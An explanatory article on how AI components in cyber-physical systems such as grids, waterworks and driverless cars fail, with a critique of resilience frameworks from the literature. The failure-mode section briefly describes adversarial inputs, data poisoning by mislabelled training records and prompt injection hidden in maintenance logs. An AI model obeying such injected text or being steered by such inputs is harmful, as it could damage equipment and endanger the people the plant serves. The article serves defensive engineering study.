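# Resilience of AI in cyber-physical systems

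## Cyber-physical systems, the AI inside them and the ways it can fail

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a system in which computers sense and act on a physical process. Power grids, waterworks, refineries, railways and cars are examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *cyber-physical systems* includes human components alongside digital, analog and physical ones, so the operator in the control room counts as part of the system.

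Many of these systems now contain AI components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by an engineer. These components forecast electricity demand, spot motors that are about to fail, suggest actions to operators and, in some places, operate equipment directly. Resilience is the ability of the whole system to maintain acceptable service during a disruption and to recover afterwards. A disruption may be a storm, a stuck valve, a lost data link, a cyberattack or a failure of the AI component itself.

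### The control loop

A control loop can keep a small town's water tank filled to two metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the target, or set point, and works out a command. An actuator, in this case a motorised inlet valve, carries out the command, the level changes, and the sensor takes its next reading. Operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment, contains many control loops, and NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

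The controller in such a loop is usually simple. A common rule, proportional-integral-derivative or PID control, fits on one line:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

The error e is the set point minus the measured level, and u is the command to the valve. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes three numbers, Kp, Ki and Kd, and can then calculate what the valve will do for any history of readings. A neural network doing the same job may have thousands or millions of numbers, all set by training, and no one can predict its behaviour by reading them.

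The loop usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer on site. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software gathers readings from PLCs spread over a wide area, shows them to operators and sends back new set points. In one layout NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. A distributed control system does similar work inside a single plant. Engineers call the whole assembly an industrial control system (ICS). Its loops are often nested, with one loop determining the set point of another, so an error in a higher loop passes to the loops below it.

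Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants typically have one more layer, a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and is meant to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers have traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from the ordinary controls, though NIST notes that some newer products let the two communicate. On the water tank, the equivalent could be a float switch that shuts the inlet at 2.5 metres whatever the controller commands. If an AI component holds the valve open by mistake, a float switch that shares no part with the failed controls still prevents a flood, but the town will eventually run out of water if the inlet stays shut.

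### AI at each level of the plant

Engineers commonly sort a plant's equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, from sensors and motors at Level 0 to business computers at Levels 4 and 5. They also use the levels to decide where to put firewalls. For instance, NIST advises firewall rules that stop a Level 4 machine from communicating directly with anything at Level 2 or below.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies matched AI uses to these levels in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The examples include potential as well as established uses, so they show where AI can be used but not how common it is.

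| Purdue level | What runs there | An AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying the readings that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model that detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Finding early signs of equipment trouble and alerting the operator |
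| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management software, databases of past readings | Predicting when equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes |

Predictive models are typical of Levels 0 to 3, according to CISA. Large language models, which generate text from patterns in large collections of writing, typically work at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. Errors at higher levels generally take longer to affect the physical process. A wrong output from a model inside a PLC can reach a valve within one cycle, while a wrong maintenance forecast usually stays in a schedule for days before it has any physical effect.

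Real plants don't fit the model neatly. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, which would link a device on the factory floor to a computer outside the plant.

### Forecasts, alarms, advice and action

The harm a wrong output can do also depends on how people and machines use it. AI components in a CPS have four roles: forecasting, raising alarms, advising operators and acting on equipment.

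The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 percent of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists machine-learning tools in use there, including one that forecasts the energy left in batteries (their state of charge) and the demand of large customers that can change their consumption (large flexible loads). Errors in these forecasts affect the grid through the schedules that people or software base on them. A bad forecast can leave too few power plants ready, or a battery empty at the evening peak.

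ERCOT also uses a tool that detects anomalies in market prices. A similar tool in a factory might track a bearing's vibration. Such tools can miss real faults or report false ones. Because real faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even when the model is accurate. If one reading in 10,000 comes from a faulty machine, a model that catches 99 percent of faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of healthy readings will raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. An operator who has just inspected 100 healthy machines has good reason to hesitate over the next alarm, even though it may be real.

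Advisory tools go further and propose what to do. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents an alarm dashboard, funded by the US Department of Energy, that runs an AI model on the premises. Choi also lists real-time guidance for operators as one purpose of AI in the control room. The operator still decides, at least formally, but how much of a safeguard this is depends on whether the operator has enough time and independent information to disagree.

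Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, has automated a tool that used to only advise its operators. The operators keep the grid's frequency at 50 hertz by balancing generation and consumption, and they correct deviations by activating control energy, a reserve available at short notice. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, describes how the tool, called the Optimizer, began as decision support. Staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took up too much time. An automated version went into operation between January and May 2025. It predicts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the most economical offers and activates them by itself, while operators keep an overview and check the results regularly. Steiner works in communications at Swissgrid, and his article gives no error rates and does not describe a fallback, the simpler automation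 or manual operation that would take over if the automated version stopped. Because operators no longer decide whether to follow the tool's advice, an error may now take effect before anyone has checked it.

Self-driving cars are the familiar example in transport, and CISA lists autonomous driving among the common applications of machine learning. Cameras and other sensors feed a learned model that identifies pedestrians, vehicles and lane markings. Planning software chooses a path, and the brakes and steering carry it out. This is the same control loop as the water tank's, run many times a second, and a driverless car has no operator to check what the model identifies before the car acts on it.

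### What resilience means

Several older engineering terms are close in meaning to resilience. Reliability describes how rarely service fails under the conditions designers planned for. American grid planners, for example, commonly provide enough generation that shortages should cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years. This target doesn't measure how the grid would perform in an ice storm worse than any they had planned for.

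Robustness is the ability to keep performance nearly unchanged under a stated range of disturbances. A robust tank controller might hold the water level at two metres for any draw between 50 and 150 litres a second. If the draw reaches 300 litres a second, perhaps because a main has burst, the controller is outside that range. Resilience then concerns whether the hospital still gets water and how soon the tank is full again. Barbeau, Carle and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction in *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, using robustness for withstanding adverse conditions and resilience for maintaining functions despite a disruption, including an attacker's successful break-in.

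The computer scientist Laprie defined resilience as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes". Meyer replaced dependability with performability, which is roughly how well a system can perform with the parts that still work. Under Meyer's definition, a system can lose some service without every loss counting as a failure. When service is reduced in limited, planned steps, engineers call it graceful degradation. In an example from Barbeau and colleagues, a nuclear plant in trouble can give up its employees' printing service but not reactor cooling.

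Functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly, can conflict with resilience. A refinery that shuts down at the first odd reading may be very safe, but it delivers no fuel while it is shut down. Other systems can't easily reach a safe state. An aircraft that develops a fault in flight, for example, has to keep flying until it can land.

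Security protects information and computers against unauthorised access, change and disruption. It deals chiefly with adversaries, but many disruptions are not deliberate. For example, a flood can disable the controls of a plant with excellent firewalls. Barbeau and colleagues argue that resilience against attackers begins with accepting that some attacks will succeed and deciding beforehand which parts of the system its owners can do without.

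### Resilience through AI and resilience of AI

Writing on the subject often merges the question of whether AI helps a system withstand storms, faults and attacks with the question of whether the system keeps delivering its service when the AI itself fails.

Barbeau and colleagues treat AI as a means to resilience. They propose using machine learning to identify the characteristics of past attacks and recognise new variants, much as a spam filter improves over time, but they concede that attackers can learn about the defences in the same way. CISA is mostly concerned with AI as a new source of failure. ERCOT's white paper considers both. It suggests that language models could give near-real-time guidance in crises such as extreme weather, but also gives reasons for doubt, including scarce training data from the power industry and a lack of adaptation to physical principles.

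Whether AI makes a system more resilient and whether the system can withstand failures of the AI are separate questions that need separate evidence. Suppose an experiment shows that a neural network finds 95 percent of the faults in a water plant. This supports the claim that AI can add resilience, but it does not show what the plant does when the network's server is down, or when the network reports a fault that isn't there and other software closes the main valve in response.

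The two goals can conflict. Better forecasts let a utility hold less reserve, which saves money but leaves a thinner margin when a forecast is wrong. AI would be most useful in rare and extreme events, which training data cover worst. CISA mentions that it is difficult to capture safety-related edge cases (unusual situations at the limits of normal operation) in industrial data.

### How an AI component fails

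The simplest cause of failure is a bad reading. Sensors stick, lose calibration or drop off the network, and software may fill the gap with the last known value or an average. A model's only information about the process comes from these readings, so its output can look normal even when they are wrong. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, the controller keeps the inlet open and the water rises until the float switch trips or, on a tank without one, the tank overflows. A PID loop would fail in the same way, but learned models often combine dozens of inputs, and one faulty input can distort the result without any sign of which sensor caused it.

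Attackers can produce the same symptom as a broken sensor by forging its readings, which Barbeau and colleagues call the feedback truthfulness problem. Staff who mistake the forgery for a fault will replace a working sensor, and the false readings will continue.

Accurate readings can also mislead a model if they describe a situation that its training data did not cover. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. A low average error in testing guarantees little about situations that were rare in the training and test data but are common in use. During a heatwave in Quebec on 22 May 2024, for example, the older of two legacy models at Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, predicted a typical decrease in load that did not come, and an operator had to intervene, according to the trade publication Verdict. That model was not one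 of the deep neural networks that the utility had put into production in October 2023, but any forecast that relies on past patterns has the same weakness. If such an error is not corrected, too little generation is left running and the grid's frequency falls.

Model drift is slower. Machines wear, and plants change their materials, recipes and equipment, until the relations that a model learned no longer hold. For instance, as a pump's impeller erodes, the pump moves less water at the same motor current. A model that learned to estimate flow from current when the pump was new will then overestimate the flow, and the reservoir that the pump feeds will gradually empty without anything looking wrong on any single day.

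An adversarial input is data deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. Unlike crudely forged readings, which would fool almost any controller, it exploits the sensitivities of one particular model. For a classifier f and a set of readings x, the attacker looks for a change δ, small enough to pass as sensor noise, for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which tiny change to each reading pushes the output fastest towards the wrong answer. An attacker without a copy can search for such changes more slowly by querying the model repeatedly. On a pipeline, altered pressure readings could make a leak look like normal operation. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process, such as a maintenance log.

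Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or relabels records before the model is trained. The model then learns a false picture of normal operation. For example, if recordings of an overheating transformer are labelled healthy, an alarm tool trained on them won't sound when a real transformer overheats, and the equipment burns out. The tampering may have happened months before, so a search of the live system finds nothing, and operators have to clean the data and retrain the model. CISA points out that training data can also be corrupted by accident. A plant might train a model on a year of readings without knowing that one machine was faulty throughout. Retraining on new data to counter drift creates another opportunity for an attacker or an unnoticed fault to corrupt the model.

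A correct output can still arrive too late. If the tank's level is rising by one centimetre a second and the command to close the valve comes 60 seconds after the level passes the set point, the water rises another 60 centimetres, far enough to trip the float switch and cut off the inflow. In a continuous loop, delay makes the controller keep correcting an error that has already gone. It overshoots, then corrects in the other direction, so the level swings up and down. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT and that links to the cloud can add delay. If the connection drops, the outcome depends on what the local equipment does without new commands. For example, a valve that holds its last position may stay in the wrong position for hours.

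Unlike a forecasting model, a language model can attach a persuasive explanation to a wrong number. It builds its answer piece by piece from probabilities learned from text, usually with some deliberate randomness, and nothing in that procedure checks the answer against the plant. If an operator asks for the pressure limit of a vessel that appears nowhere in the model's sources, the model may give a figure that looks right because it resembles the limits of similar vessels. An operator who raises the pressure to that figure may rupture the vessel.

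Failures can also spread from one system to the next. In a NIST example that involves no AI, a fault in the microwave network serving a grid's SCADA system leaves operators unable to monitor and control the grid. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance causes widespread blackouts. Refineries, water treatment and pipelines that rely on the grid may then stop too. AI can couple the actions of connected systems more tightly, which CISA lists among the reasons for concern. For example, if thousands of home batteries follow the same price forecast, they may all start charging in the same minute and overload the transformer that feeds the neighbourhood.

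Operators who rely too heavily on an AI are less likely to catch its failures. After months of correct outputs, they check less, and CISA warns that they may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. Their manual control skills also fade with disuse, yet they have to take over in the unusual conditions that the AI could not handle. Swissgrid's operators had activated control energy themselves for decades before the autopilot was introduced. An operator who has only ever supervised the autopilot would probably be slower to find the right reserve if the autopilot stops, leaving the grid out of balance for longer.

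## Literature reviews and the conceptual frameworks they propose

Control engineers study delays, security researchers study forged readings, and machine-learning researchers study distribution shift, often separately. A literature review collects and sorts this work. Many reviews also propose a conceptual framework, which is a set of categories with links between them. A useful framework can help a plant's engineers notice failures they forgot to plan for, while others mainly reorganize existing terms. One test of a framework is whether it helps an engineer decide what to do about a particular failure, such as a stuck level sensor on a water tank.

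In *Artificial intelligence in cyber physical systems*, Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues (2020) proposed a four-level framework to replace the 5C architecture, an older five-level framework from manufacturing.

### The 5C architecture

Lee, Bagheri and Kao (2015) designed the 5C architecture in *A Cyber-Physical Systems architecture for Industry 4.0-based manufacturing systems*. It is meant for factories whose machines share data over networks, which the German label "Industry 4.0" describes. Data pass through five levels in order: connection, conversion, cyber, cognition and configuration. Jay Lee explained the architecture again that year in *Smart Factory Systems*, an article for Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik.

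Suppose a factory has twenty identical milling machines, and a bearing in one of them is wearing out. At the connection level, software collects readings from the machine's controller and added sensors, along with inspection results and maintenance logs. At the conversion level, algorithms close to the machine turn the raw vibration signal into a health score or an estimate of the bearing's remaining life. Lee calls such a machine "self-aware", meaning only that software tracks its condition.

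At the cyber level, a central system compares the machine with the other nineteen and with its own history. A vibration that looks normal by itself may stand out if the other machines vibrate half as much while doing the same work. The cognition level shows people the result and the reasoning behind it, for example in a chart that links the vibration to the bearing and the bearing to scratched parts. The configuration level then sends a decision back to the factory floor. A person or a supervisory controller might slow the spindle, or move jobs to another machine until a technician replaces the bearing. In his article for the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Lee compares this level to a resilience control system.

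*Classification of cyber-physical production systems applications* (2018) uses the five levels as a grading scale. To get the top grade, a production system must adapt to disturbances by itself and return to normal behaviour as soon as possible, which is close to what engineers mean by resilience. The paper describes systems with all five levels as "extremely rare" and suggests they may not always be appropriate.

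Each level of the 5C architecture depends on data from the level below, so a bad reading can pass up through every level and lead to a bad decision that is sent back down. Comparing machines at the cyber level gives some protection. If a sensor sticks on one of twenty machines, its readings will eventually differ from those of the other nineteen. But if a software update introduces the same error into all twenty, their readings will still match and the comparison won't reveal the error.

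### From five levels to four

Radanliev and colleagues found 25 records on the journal index Web of Science and 20,700 on Google Scholar. They built their framework from over 90 articles published in the preceding decade. Even if they used all 25 Web of Science records, more than 65 articles must have come from elsewhere, so the framework depended heavily on which of the thousands of other records they chose.

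They sorted the articles with grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. They began with six guiding terms, including "economic potential", and looked for technologies and activities connected with each. They treated concepts that appeared in several articles as the most prominent. They then reduced the number of categories with Pugh controlled convergence, a design method in which engineers compare concepts and narrow them down in rounds. They put each theme in the category that fitted it best, and admit that some of the results look odd to an engineer. For example, Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6), a set of rules for addressing and sending data, appears under platforms even though it is a protocol.

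The four levels and the functions that the authors attach to them are as follows.

| Level | Function | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive communities | Self-configure | Software architectures built from agents or services, model-driven manufacturing |
| Cognitive processes | Self-aware | Business processes, data analytics, physical and human networks |
| Cognitive societies | Self-compare | Internet of Things, Internet of People, social manufacturing |
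| Cognitive platforms | Self-optimise | IPv6, model-based development platforms, real-time data distribution |

Radanliev and colleagues leave out the 5C's cyber level, which they call obsolete because the spread of connected devices and AI has put cyber elements in every level. That is true if "cyber" means anything digital, but the word has a narrower meaning in the 5C. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) describes the cyber level as a central hub that gathers information from many machines. A factory with software at every level can still lack such a hub, and its engineers would then have no easy way to notice that one machine differs from the rest.

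The new framework keeps the name of the hub's function, self-compare, and moves it to the cognitive societies. In the 5C, a program compares the health scores of twenty machines and looks for one that differs from the rest. It is much less clear what calculation the Internet of People or social manufacturing would contribute.

The number of levels also depends partly on the authors' choices. A year earlier, *A reference architecture for integrating the Industrial Internet of Things* (Radanliev, De Roure and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 118 academic and industry papers and compared them with 14 national and industrial initiatives. It used nearly the same four headings (domain communities, processes, societies and platforms) but proposed a five-level architecture. Two authors worked on both papers. If much the same literature yields five levels one year and four the next, the number probably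 doesn't describe anything in the factories.

### The claim that AI's evolution is inevitable

The 2020 paper concludes that the evolution of AI in cyber-physical systems is "inevitable" and "autonomous". It argues that the evolution is inevitable because connected devices produce so much data that only AI can analyse it in near real time and so create value from it. It calls the evolution autonomous because the number of connected devices is growing, and adds that coupled systems can evolve automatically as their technology is upgraded.

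The claim about data is plausible for some tasks. Nobody has a practical set of hand-written rules for finding pedestrians in video, for example. But many control loops, such as the PID controller on the water tank, can work without an archive of past readings. A plant can also take fewer readings or summarise them at the sensor. A large volume of data is a reason to consider AI, but its owner may decide that most of it isn't worth analysing.

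Even when a tool is useful, people must decide to install it. Swissgrid's Optimizer activates reserves automatically only because the company chose to automate that task. People also write and approve upgrades. A model that retrains itself every night comes closer to autonomous evolution, but an engineer chose to allow the retraining and can stop it.

The review treats AI's transformation by industrial devices as a postulate from the start, so it adds no independent support for that idea. It acknowledges that its analysis builds on "considerable assumptions and guesses" and calls for more empirical and philosophical research. It also infers from the differences between the 2015 and 2020 diagrams that AI is evolving faster than industry's understanding of it, but the diagrams could differ simply because two teams chose different words.

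Their last example is contact-tracing apps in the Covid-19 pandemic, where they say human input was worth more than computer data alone. This fits poorly with the claim that only AI can create value from the new data.

If people decide where AI is used in a plant, they can make the plant more resilient by keeping AI out of the safety instrumented system, or by delaying its use until they have tested a fallback. The plant's owner could only prepare for the results if AI were bound to spread by itself.

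### A stuck sensor in the four levels

If the tank's level sensor sticks at 1.8 metres, an engineer using the 5C can place the fault at the connection level and ask whether a comparison with other instruments would expose it. The four-level framework puts the sensor in the Internet of Things, under cognitive societies, and the software that analyses its readings under cognitive processes, but neither placement helps the engineer decide what to check next.

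None of the four levels lists disruptions, sets an acceptable level of service or includes a recovery time. The paper does discuss cyber risk at some length, and it criticises the Cyber Value at Risk model, which estimates the economic impact of cyber risk on a single organisation, for ignoring losses that spread through shared infrastructure. The criticism is fair, but the four levels include no measure of such losses either.

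The framework would also be difficult to disprove. If a factory reconfigured itself without anything resembling a cognitive community, a defender of the framework could classify some other technology as one. No experiment could show whether the framework is right, because it does not predict how a plant with all four levels would behave differently from a plant with three.

It does work as an inventory. The four lists include people, outside services and shared platforms that a drawing of the control loop would leave out. An engineer could go through them and ask how losing each one would affect the town's water. For instance, the model that predicts demand might rely on another company's weather service, and the operators might rely on a cloud platform to see the model's forecasts. The paper's claim that people are part of the system also agrees with NIST's definition of a CPS.

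### Frameworks for the resilience of AI

Some reviews start from disruption. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Flammini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2022) follows Laprie in defining resilience as dependability that persists through change. It sorts changes by nature (functional, environmental or technological), by prospect (foreseen, foreseeable or unforeseen) and by how quickly they happen. For a driverless shuttle, a scheduled update that installs a new vision model is a foreseen technological change, while the first snowfall of the winter is a foreseeable environmental change. The shuttle might need a way to undo the update and a way to slow down in snow, and this classification makes it easier to see when a plan covers only one of these.

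*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines several NIST definitions of resilience into one. A resilient system reduces the size, impact or duration of disruptive events, whether attacks, accidents, natural events or other changes in its surroundings. It prepares for these events, withstands and adapts to them while maintaining essential functions, and recovers fully in a time that suits its mission. The definition is specific enough to guide a test. A town testing its water tank, for example, might accept low pressure for two hours as long as the hospital has water, and expect normal service within a day.

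Eigner and colleagues surveyed the literature by application (including industry, health and finance) and by technique. They describe their survey as a position paper that sets out research they intend to do. They note that SCADA systems in industry are usually evaluated against a limited set of well-known attacks, which leaves new ones untested. They add that accuracy scores on test data do not measure performance under attack or after drift.

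In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Eigner and colleagues' account shows that the threat to such a model depends heavily on what the attacker can do. In early experiments by Huang and colleagues, the attacker knew the model's internal parameters and could alter all of its input at every step. Few attackers in a real plant would have so much access. Eigner and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume, as Gleave and colleagues did, that the attacker is another participant in the model's environment and influences what the model observes. On a road, this would be a driver who has learned which manoeuvres confuse a driverless car. Such an attacker doesn't have to break into any computer, so a defence based on keeping intruders off the network would not help.

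*Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of an AI system's own resilience. It reports that some researchers use "resilience" to mean robustness against adversarial inputs, while others mean robustness against hardware faults. Studies that measure how much disturbance a model can absorb often don't measure how quickly it recovers, and at least one study of drift compares only recovery rates.

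Their own scheme has four phases, taken from a 2012 report on natural disasters by the US National Academy of Sciences. A system prepares for a disturbance, absorbs it, recovers and adapts. For an AI component, preparation includes risk assessment and backup plans. Absorption may include graceful degradation, and adaptation means changing so that the next disturbance does less damage. Their taxonomy also includes threats that don't involve data. Radiation or electromagnetic interference can corrupt a network's stored weights, and variations in supply voltage can disturb the processor's clock and cause errors in its calculations. Employees who expect an AI system to replace them may also try to discredit it.

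Moskalenko and colleagues also discuss how to trade normal performance against resilience. In a formula from earlier work, a designer chooses the settings g that give the highest value of

η·J(g) + (1 − η)·R(g)

where J is performance under normal conditions, R is a combined score for resilience under disturbances, and η, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Suppose design A scores 0.98 in normal use and 0.60 for resilience, while design B scores 0.94 and 0.80. With η at 0.9, A wins by 0.942 to 0.926. With η at 0.5, B wins by 0.87 to 0.79. The two designs tie when η is about 0.83. The formula makes the choice explicit, but it can't tell a utility what η should be, and a single score for R can hide a long outage behind good results elsewhere.

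The review's research hypothesis is that an AI system can be naturally resilient, without extra protective equipment, if its designers choose the right architecture and training. The review concludes that its findings confirm this potential. However, the evidence consists largely of separate methods for separate properties, and the review acknowledges that very few studies consider more than one property at a time. Such studies don't show that one network would have all the properties together. For example, training a network to resist adversarial inputs might make it slower to adapt after the process changes.

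The AI system's resilience can also differ from the plant's. The model that controls the tank's inlet may score well for recovery if it regains its accuracy ten minutes after an attack, but the tank could have overflowed in the first five. Conversely, a model that never recovers may do no harm if a PID controller takes over at once.

### Frameworks for the whole system

*Resilient Cyberphysical Systems and their Application Drivers* (Chaterji, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) is a research roadmap for complete systems. It covers failures from bugs or ageing, attacks by outsiders or insiders, and unexpected inputs from the physical environment. It discusses both resilience by design and resilience by reaction.

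Resilience by design means preparing the system before it runs by carefully developing and checking its software and hardware. The water tank, for example, might have a second level sensor of a different make. Resilience by reaction means detecting trouble during operation and reconfiguring the system. Software might detect that the reported level has not changed for an hour although the inlet was open, and switch to an estimate calculated from the flow meters.

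Chaterji and colleagues argue that designers can prepare only for what existing knowledge allows them to predict, and that a system with elaborate protection against imagined problems may become more fragile when something else happens. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data so closely that it performs badly on new data. Reaction has weaknesses too. If the software that looks for stuck sensors wrongly flags a working sensor, it will replace a good reading with a worse estimate. Chaterji and colleagues expect designers to use lessons from reaction in later designs, so that the next tank would have the flow-meter estimate from the start.

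On drift, they advise engineers to treat deployment as the start of a model's life. They also note that a change in the software that supplies the data can cause drift, even if the physical process stays the same. A new version of a sensor's software might report the level in centimetres instead of metres, so a model that expects a value near 2 would receive 200. They warn that when many PLCs in a plant run identical software, one vulnerability can disrupt all of them. A spare PLC of the same kind therefore protects against a broken circuit board but not against an attack on the shared code.

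Van Bossuyt, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2022), in *Model Based Resilience Engineering for Design and Assessment of Mission Critical Systems*, treat resilience as a property of the mission. Throughout the system's life cycle, they use model-based systems engineering, in which engineers describe a system's parts and connections in linked models instead of separate documents. Their case study is a group of uncrewed aircraft and boats that patrols coastal waters for national security. One advantage of this focus is that it accounts for missions that can continue after a part fails. For example, if an aircraft's image-recognition model stops working, a boat might cover the same stretch of coast more slowly.

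Engineers can explore such losses in a model before building anything, but they have to specify how each part might fail. This is difficult for AI and other black-box components, which the paper identifies as an added complication for assessment. If the engineers assume that an image-recognition model either works or stops, their analysis will miss the case where it keeps running but wrongly reports that the sea is empty.

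*Cyber-Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and colleagues, 2025) examines the difficulty of fitting AI into a CPS. It contrasts AI's principle that "good things happen probabilistically" with the CPS principle that "all bad things must not happen", and classifies 104 studies by the constraints they address, the AI's purpose and the approach to the problem. The constraints are uncertainty from the model, data, network or physical process, and limited resources, including computing power, network capacity, sensors and people. Purpose covers whether the AI has to respond in real time and whether it acts directly or only supplies information. Approach covers how far a solution depends on one field and how much of the system it changes.

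The scheme also divides integration into three phases, design, development and deployment, with three steps each. The design phase, for example, consists of planning, acquiring data and processing it. The scheme is useful for asking whether a model that works in a laboratory will still work on a small controller that also runs other tasks. It is less useful for assessing recovery, since a study can address uncertainty or scarce resources without involving a disruption or showing how a system returns to normal.

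Bulusu (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systemization of knowledge"), has the most precise scheme for disruptions. He starts from a general model of a control loop:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

For the water tank, x is the true level at step k, u is the command to the valve, and w is a disturbance such as a sudden draw of water. The sensor reading y depends on the true level and on measurement noise v. The controller π works from an estimate, x̂, and a target, r, rather than from the true level. A fault or an attack can affect any of these functions or signals, or the timing between them.

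Bulusu then classifies each disturbance by origin, layer and effect. The origin may be unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic", his term for a mismatch between the software's model of the system and the physical reality. The six layers are the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware and network, and the three effects are corrupted values, wrong timing and model mismatch. Together, these categories give 54 combinations. A stuck level sensor is an unintentional sensor fault that corrupts values, and a forged reading differs from it only in origin. A drone that takes on a heavier load without new control settings has a control-semantic fault, even though nobody attacked it and none of its parts broke.

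In one of Bulusu's examples, the RockDrone attack, a sound at the right pitch makes a drone's gyroscope resonate and report false rotation. The estimator uses this reading, and the controller corrects for movement that isn't happening, which makes the drone unstable. Because the attacker never touches the software, a monitor that checks only whether the program follows its proper sequence would not stop the attack. Bulusu concludes that no single defence is enough, and that engineers should ask which combinations each defence covers.

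He lists four gaps in the research: machine learning used in control without guarantees of stability, manipulation of the physical model, mismatches between formal models and firmware, and a lack of records that would let investigators reconstruct a failure. His six layers do not fully cover AI. A learned model can serve as the estimator or the controller, but no layer covers its training data, where poisoning takes place, and none covers the operator who has to take over.

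The table compares the frameworks. The last column gives a test that each one would permit, whether or not its authors propose it.

| Framework | Whose resilience | Which disruptions | Which phases | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radanliev and colleagues | Not defined; the framework covers machines, services and people | None listed; cyber risk in general | None | None follows from the framework |
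| Lee, Bagheri and Kao | Machines and production lines | Wear and malfunction | Diagnosis, then adjustment | Install a worn bearing and time the response |
| Flammini and colleagues | Autonomous systems | Functional, environmental and technological changes | Short, medium and long-term change | Update a model and check that the service stays dependable |
| Eigner and colleagues | AI systems | Attacks, accidents, natural events, changed surroundings | Prepare, withstand and adapt, recover | Attack a model and time its return to full function |
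| Moskalenko and colleagues | AI systems | Attacks, hardware faults, changes in data | Prepare, absorb, recover, adapt | Repeat a disturbance and compare loss and recovery each time |
| Chaterji and colleagues | Whole CPS | Failures, attacks, unexpected inputs | Before and during operation | Compare responses to expected and unexpected faults |
| Van Bossuyt and colleagues | A mission with several vehicles | System failures, cyber and AI vulnerabilities | Whole life cycle | Remove a part from the model and see whether the mission continues |
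| Lee, Chae and colleagues | AI as a part of a CPS | Uncertainty and scarce resources | Design, development, deployment | Slow the network and check whether answers still arrive in time |
| Bulusu | Control loops | 54 combinations of origin, layer and effect | Monitor, tolerate, mitigate | Inject a fault from each combination |

A plant would probably need at least two of these frameworks. Its engineers could use Moskalenko and colleagues' phases to plan what the AI component does during a disturbance, and Bulusu's combinations to find faults elsewhere in the loop that reach the AI through its inputs.

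### What a review can establish

A review can reliably describe what researchers have studied, because others can check its claims against the same studies. For example, Moskalenko and colleagues report that few studies measure more than one property of resilience. Anyone planning an experiment can use this finding to choose measurements that are rarely made together. It is also a reason not to compare results from two papers merely because both use the word "resilient".

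The review's selection and classification rules limit what its totals can show. Lee, Chae and colleagues exclude studies that apply AI to a CPS without modifying either, so their 104 studies can't show how often engineers ignore the constraints. They also classify a study as non-real-time if it doesn't mention timing. A paper about a valve controller that has to respond within 50 milliseconds would therefore count as non-real-time if it didn't state that deadline.

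Reviews are a poor source for how often failures happen. Bulusu started from well-known attacks and defences and followed connections from one work to the next. This is a sensible way to find interesting mechanisms, but it favours failures that somebody considered worth publishing. He writes that mismatches between software and physical reality often account for a large share of real failures, but the works he collected cannot confirm this because they are not a sample of real failures. Maintenance logs and accident reports would be better evidence. Gaps in the literature can also mislead, since a utility may have solved a problem years ago without publishing anything about it.

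A review cannot show that a particular plant will keep running. It may cover fifty papers in which a method works, but those papers did not test the method with that plant's sensors, operators and weather. Frameworks help only if somebody turns their categories into conditions that a system can fail. *A Formal Resilience Framework for Cyber-Physical Embodied Systems under Device-Level Cyberattacks* (2026) does this for robots and similar machines, with logical conditions for how much disruption and degradation they can tolerate and whether a remedy is feasible. *RobResilience* (2026) evaluates a formal framework for such machines in simulation.

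## Formal definitions and measures of resilience

Engineers often measure resilience by plotting how much service a system delivers over time. This performance curve is level in normal operation, drops when a disruption begins and climbs as the system recovers. For a waterworks, the curve might show the volume of water delivered each hour.

A common score divides the service delivered during a disruption by normal service over the same period:

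R = ∫ Q(t) dt / ∫ Q₀(t) dt, with both integrals running from t₀ to t₀ + T

Q(t) is the actual service at time t, and Q₀(t) is the normal service. The disruption begins at t₀, and T is the length of the time window. A score of 1 means customers lost no service, and 0 means they received none.

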